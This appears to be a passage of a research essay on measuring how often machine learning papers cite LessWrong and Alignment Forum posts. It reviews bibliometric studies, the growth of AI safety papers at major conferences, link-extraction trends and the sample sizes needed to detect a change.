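To look for the shift, one can compare the post's monthly citations before and after the paper first appeared on arXiv. The period before is often short. It lasted 150 days for the grokking post and about seven weeks for the refusal post, which is little time for other researchers to read a post, do their own work and write it up. In *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations*, only 156,528 of some 16 million citations (about 1%) dated from on or before the day of publication. A comparison for a single post may therefore rest on a handful of citations, and combining many version pairs would give a more reliable answer.

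The timing of the citing papers also complicates the comparison. A paper that comes out a month after the arXiv version was probably mostly finished before it, and may still cite the post because its authors didn't update the reference. Other authors may replace the post with the arXiv paper when they revise their work. Using the first arXiv version of each citing paper shows what its authors cited at the time.

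Citations of a post may also fall after the paper appears because interest in most work fades eventually. Posts of a similar age and subject that never became papers, such as the logit lens post, provide a comparison. If citations of posts with papers fall much faster than citations of these posts, authors are probably switching to the papers. If both fall at the same rate, age is a better explanation.

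### The advice to put posts on arXiv

Some forum users have urged authors to upload their research posts to arXiv, partly to make them easier to cite. They argue that an arXiv paper is easier to find through Google Scholar, which also shows its citations, and that this may bring more readers and then more citations. They also think an arXiv reference looks more credible in a machine learning paper than a link to a forum. They recommend this only for posts that would fit in among research papers, and not for most LessWrong posts.

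The argument about finding and counting citations is well founded. Miura and Sakata excluded several preprint servers from their study because those servers don't issue DOIs, so citations of their preprints can't be tracked systematically. Forum posts have the same problem, but arXiv papers don't.

The disagreement is mostly about the effort of putting posts on arXiv. Supporters suggested that a post that already looks like a paper could take less than an hour to submit. But arXiv's moderators declined the grokking post when Nanda submitted it as a PDF printed from the web page, which other users thought had failed because of its formatting. Nanda then had the post typeset in LaTeX, and arXiv declined that version too. It eventually accepted the updated version, which had five authors.

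In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda wrote that publishing the work academically had made it "more legitimate-seeming, more citable, more respectable". Nanda also thought attention on Twitter had done much more than academic publication to make people aware of the work. This is one author's impression, but it is a reason not to assume that the paper caused all the citations that came after it.

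As more authors follow the advice, their work becomes easier to find in citation indexes, but fewer of its citations are likely to go to the forums and be included in a count of forum references. Researchers who record which posts have a paper, and when each paper appeared, can calculate the trend separately for posts without one.

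## What have existing studies measured?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often machine learning papers cite LessWrong or Alignment Forum posts, though such counts exist for other blogs. Studies of AI safety research have mostly left out forum posts, and one that collected thousands of posts didn't check which papers cite them.

According to an answer to *Is there a place to find the most cited LW articles*, LessWrong has no live count of its most cited posts, only a one-time analysis from late 2023. That analysis ranks posts by pingbacks, which are links from other LessWrong posts, so it doesn't count citations in papers.

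### A direct count for another blog

The Scholarly Kitchen is a blog about academic publishing. In *A Bibliometric Analysis of The Scholarly Kitchen* (2023), Cem Özel, a librarian at Sabancı University in Istanbul, used Scopus to find out how often publications cite it:

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Publications that cite the blog | 544 |
| Posts cited | 420 |
| Citations of all posts | 646 |
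| Citations of the most cited post | 32 |

This kind of result is missing for the forums. It covers two of the three quantities defined at the start, the citations of a single post and the total. It also gives the number of citing publications, but not their share, which would require the number of publications in Scopus that could have cited the blog. The 544 publications cite 28,161 works, of which 1.5% are the blog's posts. That percentage can't be generalized to other publications, because all 544 cite the blog at least once.

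Most posts had few citations, with an average of about 1.5. The most cited post, a 2012 piece on groups of journals that cite each other to raise their rankings, peaked at six citations in 2016. With so few citations, a single author can noticeably change the total. Robert Holley commented under the analysis that 26 of the 81 references in a 2018 article by Holley were to the blog. If Scopus recorded them all, that article supplied 4% of the 646 citations.

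The count was possible because Scopus keeps references to works it doesn't index, as Culbert and colleagues found when they compared it with OpenAlex. Özel doesn't name the search field, but the results are sorted by the cited work's source (the journal, book or website named in the reference), so Özel presumably searched for the blog's name in that field.

The source was listed as "Scholarly Kitchen" for 349 of the 420 posts and "Scholarly Kitchen Blog" for the other 71. An exact-match search for the shorter name would have missed those 71 posts (17%), while a search for the phrase "Scholarly Kitchen" anywhere in the source field would have found both names. Neither search would find a reference that gives only the post's title and web address. If different authors cited the same post under different names, it could also appear twice among the 420, although the total of 646 citations would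 still be right.

The London School of Economics (LSE), which runs several academic blogs, has also used Scopus to count citations of its posts. LSE (2017) charted the blogs' yearly citations and readership from 2011 to 2016, and both grew. In a companion analysis, LSE (2017) reports that academics who regularly cite the blogs don't necessarily read them regularly, and several interviewees called themselves "sporadic readers". Citations of LessWrong could likewise come from researchers who found one post through a search or a colleague and don't follow the site.

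### Would a Scopus search work for the forums?

A search by source would find only some references to forum posts. The forums have more names than The Scholarly Kitchen does, including "LessWrong", "Less Wrong", "Alignment Forum" and "AI Alignment Forum", and authors don't always put the name in the same part of the reference. Such a search could find Belrose and colleagues' reference to the logit lens post, but not references that name the forum only in the link or as the author. Searching the whole reference would catch more.

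Coverage is the bigger obstacle. Scopus normally wouldn't include a paper that exists only on arXiv, and it would also omit links in footnotes. A count from Scopus would therefore be a minimum for formally published papers, and it could be far below the number for machine learning as a whole.

Still, anyone with access to Scopus could use this search to get a quick first count. Limiting it to the proceedings of a few machine learning conferences, and dividing by the number of papers in them, would also give the share of papers that cite the forums. They would first need to test the search on papers known to cite the forums, because Özel's study doesn't measure recall even for The Scholarly Kitchen.

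### Forum posts and arXiv papers in one data set

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (*Understanding AI alignment research*, 2022) came closest to having the data needed to measure how often papers cite forum posts. They collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, along with blogs, books, newsletters and interview transcripts. They also collected about 28,000 LessWrong posts, but used them only as a baseline to compare the alignment research against.

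They downloaded every forum post from GreaterWrong on 21 March 2022, except event announcements, so the forum data were close to complete. For arXiv, they started with a 2020 bibliography and added papers from two other reading lists, an alignment newsletter and their own searches, so the arXiv data depended on what people had put on lists.

The number of arXiv papers on Kirchner and colleagues' lists seemed to fall sharply after 2019, while the number of forum posts kept rising. They suspected that the lists had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers from their titles and abstracts. They ran it on all the papers in arXiv's cs.AI section, and it picked out 4,621. With these included, the number of arXiv papers increased about as fast as the number of forum posts.

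The correction also makes arXiv papers look more numerous than forum posts. In the original data, the posts outnumber the papers by three to one. Adding the 4,621 papers the classifier selected brings the papers to about 5,300, assuming little overlap with the original 707, and they then outnumber the posts by about 2.5 to one. Neither ratio is very reliable. When the classifier was tested on pairs of an alignment paper and another paper that alignment papers cite, it ranked the alignment paper higher only about 75% of the time, so some of the papers it selected are probably about other subjects.

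Kirchner and colleagues converted each work's title and abstract (or opening paragraphs, for posts without an abstract) into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then used software to sort the works into five groups. Theoretical work, such as research on the foundations of alignment, tended to be on the forum, and applied work, such as research on language models, tended to be on arXiv. Authors who build on theoretical work may therefore have only a post to cite, while those who build on applied work may more often have a paper. Kirchner and colleagues didn't test whether citations follow this pattern.

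To train the classifier, Kirchner and colleagues needed examples of AI papers that aren't about alignment. They collected 1,679 other arXiv papers that the original 707 cite, but not the forum posts that those 707 cite. The study therefore measured how much research is on each site and what it is about, but not how often papers cite the posts.

The paper's own bibliography has 54 references, eight of which are to posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Five of the eight include a link, and the other three give only the author, title, year and "Alignment Forum". A search for links to the two sites would miss those three and would also pick up a link to the Alignment Forum's front page, which isn't a citation of a post.

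The published data set could still help count these citations. Its list of posts could be used to match titles, and its arXiv papers could be searched for forum references if the text includes their bibliographies. But the data end in 2022, and the 707 papers come partly from sources popular with forum users, including a reading list posted on the Alignment Forum. Such papers probably cite the forums more than other machine learning papers do.

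### How studies of AI safety research left the forums out

In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic counted publications on AI safety from 1985 to 2019 in Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. They adjusted their search terms in Scopus until about 90% of the results in a sample were relevant, then used the same terms in all three databases. They tuned the search for precision but didn't measure its recall.

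Each step made forum posts less likely to be included. Scopus and Web of Science don't normally give posts records of their own. Google Scholar has records for some, but the search terms were tuned to the vocabulary of the publications in Scopus. Conference papers and journal articles made up almost 88% of the documents found, and reviews, books and book chapters made up most of the rest. Any forum posts would be in the "other" category, which made up less than 3% of the documents.

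Juric and colleagues acknowledge that a considerable amount of interesting research never appears in peer-reviewed outlets, and that some of it appears only in blogs and their comments. They thought this made ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented. Because they counted publications, not references, their study can't show whether published papers cite the blogs.

Their definition of AI safety was also very broad. It included fairness, privacy and explainability, and "decision trees" and "fuzzy systems" were among the most common keywords. The journal with the most papers on technical safety was *Expert Systems with Applications*. A search of these publications would probably find that only a tiny share cite the forums, even if AI alignment researchers cited the forums all the time.

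Later studies have used better lists of papers but have the same gap. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, covers only peer-reviewed research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list LessWrong and the Alignment Forum among the sources they left out, and say that a truly comprehensive analysis would include them.

In their next study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics. They note that new safety research often comes out as preprints and blog posts, but they added only the preprints, from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Their topic analysis used mainly titles and abstracts, where citations of forum posts would hardly ever appear.

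However, they also retrieved the full text of all but 19 of the 3,555 papers, so that a language model could judge how far each paper engages with the other field. Searching those texts for forum references would be a fairly small job, and would show what share of safety papers and what share of ethics papers cite the forums, up to July 2025. The safety figure would be a direct measurement, though it would depend on the choice of laboratories and wouldn't represent machine learning in general.

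### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied the same divide between AI safety and AI ethics through co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They kept papers that matched at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model then classified as relevant, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

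They built a network of authors, linking any two who had written a paper together. After they removed authors with only one paper in the data, 4,564 remained. About 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. Connections between the fields depended on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers.

Forum posts could not appear in this data because Roytburg and Miller used only conference proceedings. They excluded even arXiv preprints, partly because preprints aren't peer reviewed and partly to avoid counting the same work twice. People who write only on the forums are therefore missing from the network, and forum authors who also publish at these conferences appear only through their conference papers.

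Roytburg and Miller considered using citations but decided against it because they regard citations as a noisy sign of how researchers receive each other's work. Co-authorship shows direct collaboration more clearly, but, as they acknowledge, it misses influence that passes through citations. A researcher can cite a post by someone they have never worked with, and Roytburg and Miller's own bibliography includes a forum post.

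The study is more useful for its list of 102,329 papers, which would be a good set to search for citations of forum posts at the main conferences, although it lacks the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML. Anyone doing the search would have to obtain the full texts. They would also have to state whether the share of papers citing the forums was for the whole list or for the filtered papers, since the whole list is 16 times as large.

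### Studies of references and links

Two other studies used methods closer to a forum count, but looked for different things.

*From Insights to Actions* (2024) examined how interpretability and analysis research influences other work on language technology. It started with every paper published at two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, from 2018 to 2023, then used Semantic Scholar to collect the works these papers cite and the works that cite them. The resulting network contains 185,384 papers.

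Forum citations are fairly easy to find in interpretability papers, but the study's citation network leaves out any post that has no record in Semantic Scholar, however many of the papers cite it. Repeating the study with the text of the papers' bibliographies would avoid this problem.

*The Rise of Open Science* (2023) extracted links to data and methods from the text of arXiv papers and ranked the websites they led to. GitHub came first and was especially popular in computer science. Over time, the links became more concentrated on a few websites.

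The study can't provide a full-text count of links to the forums. It would include a link to a forum post only if the software classified it as a link to data or a method, and a ranking of the ten most common websites would show the forums only if papers linked to them very often. Applying the same procedure to all links and counting those to the forums' domains would produce a full-text count.

### Newer databases that try to include posts

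Since 2022, the main progress has been in collecting the literature. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a database of about 13,000 studies of how neural networks work internally. The researchers included blogs because the usual academic databases don't index them. Three people checked 100 random records and found more than 90% accurate. The database is for finding research by subject and method, so it helps identify posts but doesn't count the papers that cite them.

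*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong post from 2026, describes another database, with almost 4,000 papers. Its author began with about 350 papers that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had found through searches and existing lists. The author then collected about 8,000 papers that cite at least three of these, and Claude classified about 3,000 of them as clearly about AI safety.

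This method uses citations to find papers, and the author warns that it underrepresents blog posts and anything else without an arXiv version. The first search found only a couple of forum posts, too few to show which papers cite the forums. The choice of the first 350 papers also affects everything that follows. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study of co-authorship, has a similar limitation because it used LessWrong and the Alignment Forum to help choose its 200 papers. The share of those papers that cite the forums could be higher than the share across AI safety research as a whole.

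A comment on the database illustrates how a citation search can miss work published on a website. Many of the interpretability papers on transformer-circuits.pub also have arXiv versions, but a former member of the team behind the site hadn't noticed these versions because they had almost no citations. If other researchers mostly cite the website, searching for citations of the arXiv versions will find very little, however influential the work is.

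The database's author was working on adding forum posts, using the code of the Alignment Research Dataset, a public collection of posts and papers. A commenter who maintains that code said that it needed work and didn't yet collect comments, and that the copy of the data on the sharing site Hugging Face was out of date. Even a complete collection would supply only the posts, so someone would still have to search the papers for references to them.

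## Have citations of forum posts grown since 2020?

The number of forum citations in machine learning papers has probably grown a good deal since 2020, because researchers now publish far more papers on AI safety, which are the most likely to cite the forums. Nobody seems to have published a yearly count, so it is unknown whether a typical safety paper cites the forums more often than it used to.

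### Three factors behind the total

Splitting a year's total into three factors shows where any growth comes from. Let $M$ be the number of machine learning papers that year, $f$ the fraction of them about AI safety or interpretability, and $r$ the average number of forum references in each of those papers. The number of forum references in safety and interpretability papers is then

$$R = M \times f \times r.$$

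For example, if 2% of 10,000 papers are about safety or interpretability, and these papers average 0.5 forum references each, they contain 100 forum references. A complete total also includes references from papers on other subjects, which sometimes cite the forums too.

A rise in each factor means something different:

| What rises | Total references | Citing-paper share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
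| $M$ | Rises | Stays the same | The field publishes more papers |
| $f$ | Rises | Rises | More papers are on subjects whose authors cite the forums |
| $r$ | Rises | Usually rises | Authors who write about safety cite the forums more |

The last row includes the word "usually" because $r$ can also rise when papers that would have cited one post cite three instead. This adds references but no citing papers.

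### The number of machine learning papers

Three of the largest conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 3,669 papers in 2020 and 12,249 in 2025, 3.3 times as many. The growth began before 2020. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024 at those three conferences plus AAAI and IJCAI, although IJCAI didn't take place in 2014. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that ICLR grew especially fast, to about nineteen times its 2017 size by 2025.

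arXiv as a whole has grown more slowly. An unofficial compilation by TextQuery puts it at about 105,000 new papers in 2015 and 244,000 in 2024. These totals cover every subject on arXiv, including physics and mathematics, so they are a poor substitute for a count of machine learning papers.

### The fraction about AI safety

The most detailed yearly figures come from a 2026 LessWrong post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* The post used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at the three conferences since 2019 into four classes, based on their titles and abstracts: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety, and the largest subject among these was interpretability, with 657 papers.

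| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The post gives no error rate for the labels and describes the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes as fuzzy. The table also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and reports, where much safety research appears, so it is a better measure of how far safety has entered the main conferences than of how much safety research has grown as a whole.

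In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) found a similar rise in 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, with the sharpest change between 2023 and 2024. The two studies aren't independent, because they use nearly the same four classes, closely related DeepSeek models and many of the same papers. But Silva and Oduro also checked their labels against those of a model from a different family, which matched on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research.

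How fast the fraction has grown depends on how strict the definition is. Silva and Oduro first kept every paper that might be about safety, then removed those that treat it as a side issue. They report that the fraction was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher before this screening in every year, and conclude that the screening didn't create the trend. They seem right about the direction, but the screening makes a large difference to the growth rate. The stricter fraction grew 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%. Adding 1.5 to 2 points to both figures gives a rise from 2–2.5% to about 8%, which is only three- to fourfold.

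Definitions of safety also select different papers. Roytburg and Miller count robustness and formal verification as safety. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 of the papers in Roytburg and Miller's safety category and found that their own screening had classed only 27% as safety. Papers on the robustness of image classifiers probably cite the forums less than papers on deceptive models do, so a broad definition gives a higher $f$ and a lower $r$. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gives an older estimate that safety makes up 2% of AI research, but it uses yet another denominator and doesn't belong on the same trend line.

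A research topic can also stop being specific to AI safety. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 arXiv papers from 2021 on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements, and 1,777 from 2025. It attributes the rise to the method becoming standard practice in machine learning. Counting all 1,777 as safety papers would add many authors who have little reason to cite a forum. A study of growth should decide once whether such a topic counts as safety research and apply that decision to every year.

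Growth in $f$ alone could have roughly quadrupled the share of papers that cite a forum post. Suppose 10% of safety papers and 0.1% of other papers cite a forum post in both 2020 and 2025. With the fractions in the table, the share for the three conferences would rise from 0.17% to 0.70%.

### Forum references per safety paper

No yearly figures for $r$ seem to exist, but safety papers have multiplied so much that total forum references could have fallen only if $r$ dropped sharply. The three conferences accepted 26 safety papers in 2020 and 744 in 2025. If the 2020 papers averaged one forum reference each, the 2025 papers would contain fewer in total only if they averaged less than 0.035, or about one for every 29 papers. Under Silva and Oduro's looser count, the number of safety papers grew about tenfold, so $r$ would have to fall by about 90% to cancel the growth.

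A smaller fall in $r$ is quite possible. Much of the growth in safety papers comes from researchers outside the organisations that have traditionally worked on safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* searched the papers' first pages and acknowledgments for names on a list of such organisations and funders. It found a connection in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 it could retrieve from 2026. Researchers without these connections may read the forums less.

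Suppose only the connected papers cite the forums, and they do so at a constant rate. Then $r$ fell by 72% between 2019 and 2026, while the total number of references rose 30-fold. Five papers is a very small base, and by the post's own estimate its count missed about 10% of affiliations, so these figures only illustrate how the total and $r$ can move in opposite directions.

The subjects of safety papers have changed too. In Silva and Oduro's data, agent foundations, the theoretical study of how idealised agents reason and decide, went from 6 of the 34 safety papers in 2020 to about 8 of 1,282 in 2025. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical alignment research tends to be on the forums, so this change would lower $r$. Interpretability's share of safety papers also fell, from 56% to 33%, but the number of interpretability papers rose from 19 to about 417, so citations of interpretability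 posts could have increased a lot even while $r$ fell.

Older posts also compete with newer work for citations. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) found that 62% of the citations in papers on reward models, which score a language model's answers, go to papers less than two years old. In papers on evaluation metrics, a slower-moving subject, the figure was 47%. If authors also favor recent forum posts, a fixed list of posts from 2020 will receive fewer citations per paper over time, even if authors cite newer posts as often as they once cited those. A study of $r$ should therefore include posts of all ages.

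Citations of a single post would be easier to track, but dated counts seem to be missing for those too. Belrose and colleagues credited the logit lens post in 2023, and *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* did so in November 2026. Authors still cite the post, then, but two examples aren't enough to tell whether citations have become more or less common. To find out, one could count the citing papers for each year and divide by the number of interpretability papers published that year. The first full year would be 2021, because the post came out during 2020.

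Someone could measure $r$ fairly quickly by extending *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which retrieved the full texts of about 2,300 safety papers and has public code. Searching those texts for forum references would give a figure for every year from 2019 to 2026. The paper suggests adding forum posts and citation networks in future work.

### Links of all kinds have grown too

Forum links may have become more common simply because papers now contain more links of every kind. To measure this background trend, Obadage and colleagues extracted links from 364,744 arXiv papers from 1992 to 2024. They used five versions of each paper, and the average number of links per paper rose in all five:

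| Version searched | 2015 | 2022 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF text and link layer | 8.8 | 28 | 3.2 times |
| Markdown | 6.8 | 24 | 3.5 times |
| HTML | 5.8 | 26 | 4.5 times |
| LaTeX source | 4.5 | 16 | 3.6 times |
| GROBID XML | 0.9 | 3 | 3.3 times |

The averages dipped around 2019, peaked in 2022, fell in 2023 and partly recovered in 2024. The 2024 figure is the least certain because the data for that year are probably incomplete. All the figures are based on links that the software extracted, which have not been checked for correctness.

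Suppose a study finds 5 forum links per 1,000 papers in 2015 and 15 in 2022. At 8.8 links per paper in 2015 and 28 in 2022, forum links would have fallen slightly as a share of all links, from 57 to 54 per 100,000. The threefold rise in forum links per paper would be real, but it would give no reason to think that authors had turned to the forums in particular.

Links to forums and links in general can grow for different reasons, which weakens the comparison. Obadage and colleagues connect the general increase with code repositories, model-sharing sites and data archives. Clickable links to papers in bibliographies may also have contributed, since they made up many of the links found when Obadage and colleagues checked papers by hand. Changing the bibliography template can add dozens of these links to a paper without adding any citations.

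*The Rise of Open Science* provides a second control. It covers 1.06 million arXiv papers from 2011 to 2021 and sorts their links into data, methods (such as code) and supplementary, which includes news stories and personal websites. Most forum links would probably be supplementary. In computer science, data links rose from 0.08 per paper in 2011 to 0.26 in 2020, and methods links rose from 0.20 to 0.50.

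The study gives no matching figures for supplementary links, but its other results allow a rough estimate. Data links made up about 15% of all links in computer science papers in 2011, and more recently about 22%. This implies that supplementary links rose by roughly two-thirds, from about 0.25 to 0.42 per paper, while data links more than tripled. If that is right, links in general are too demanding a standard for forum links. It would be fairer to compare forum links with links to other blogs in the same papers.

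The two studies' figures can't form a single series. *The Rise of Open Science* found a link in 18.7% of papers and averaged about 0.6 links per paper, far below Obadage and colleagues' figures, at least partly because it searched LaTeX source. Using one study for the early years and the other for later ones would show an enormous increase that never happened. The earlier study also mostly covers years before 2020, so the recent comparison has to use the links Obadage and colleagues released, preferably only those from computer science papers.

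### What can create or hide a trend

A change in a citation index can look like a change in how often papers cite forum posts. In 2022, Slattery reported that Google Scholar had begun to list some EA Forum posts. Someone who counted citations to those posts before the change and again a year later might have seen a jump because Scholar had more records. Collecting all the citations on one day avoids this problem, unless the index processes recent papers' bibliographies better than old ones. Link extraction that works better on recent papers also makes citations appear to grow, so a study should correct each period's count using the recall measured for that period.

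When a forum post also has a paper version, some citations go to the paper instead of the post. If more authors now put their posts on arXiv than in 2020, counting only references to forum posts understates how much the forums' influence has grown.

Total citations can rise while citations per post fall, if the number of posts grows faster than the number of citations. Suppose citations of forum posts double from 100 to 200 a year while the number of posts triples from 2,000 to 6,000. The average post then receives 0.033 citations a year instead of 0.05. A report on growth should therefore specify whether it measures total citations or citations per post.

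Counts for recent years are often incomplete. The 2026 figures above lack NeurIPS, and indexes take time to add new papers. Leaving out the current year avoids most of the indexing delay. Grouping citations by the year the cited work was published also makes recent years look lower, because newer posts have had less time to collect citations. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) suggests this lag as a possible reason for an apparent fall in citations of AI papers published after 2020. Counting by the citing paper's year avoids the lag.

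*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* warns that its database probably lacks some papers from 2020 and 2021, so a yearly count from it would make both safety research and its references to forum posts appear to grow faster than they did. It found most of the papers through the works they cite, and a paper from 2020 can't cite work that came out later.

### How many papers a comparison needs

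Forum citations are rare in machine learning as a whole, so a small sample can easily miss a real change. Suppose the citing-paper share rose from 0.5% to 1%. The usual formula for the number of papers needed in each year is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares. The value of $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which means a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. The value of $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. This gives

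$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times (0.004975 + 0.0099)}{0.005^2} \approx 4{,}700.$$

A sample of that size would contain only about 24 citing papers in the first year and 47 in the second. Detecting a smaller rise, from 0.5% to 0.75%, would take about 15,600 papers a year. Missed references also increase the sample needed. If the search finds only 80% of citing papers in both years, true shares of 0.5% and 1% are measured as 0.4% and 0.8%, and detecting the rise takes about 5,850 papers a year.

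The three conferences had only 3,669 papers in 2020, but the larger number in 2025 compensates for the small 2020 sample. Searching every paper from both years would give about 92% power to detect a rise from 0.5% to 1% in the share of papers citing forum posts, if the search missed no citations.

Detecting a change among safety papers alone is harder. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would require about 430 safety papers in each year, and there were only 26 in 2020. Combining 2020, 2021 and 2022 gives 105. If 20% of those cited a forum post, a comparison with the 744 papers from 2025 would reliably detect only a rise of about 12 percentage points or more. To detect a smaller change, a study would have to add safety papers from arXiv, workshops or other conferences.

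### Grading the claims

| Claim about the period since 2020 | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Authors publish more machine learning papers | Supported | Conference totals show it directly |
| A larger fraction of the papers is about AI safety | Supported | Strict and loose definitions both show a rise, though of very different sizes |
| Papers contain more forum references in total | Plausible | Forum references per safety paper would have to fall by about 90% or more to cancel the growth in safety papers |
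| A larger share of machine learning papers cites the forums | Plausible | The growing safety fraction favours it, but a smaller fall in citing among safety papers could cancel it |
| Safety papers cite the forums more often | Unmeasured | There is no yearly count, and the changes in authors and subjects suggest a fall |
| Papers cite the logit lens post more often | Unmeasured | Examples from different years don't give a rate |
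| Forum links have grown faster than other links | Unmeasured | Only the growth in other links has been counted |
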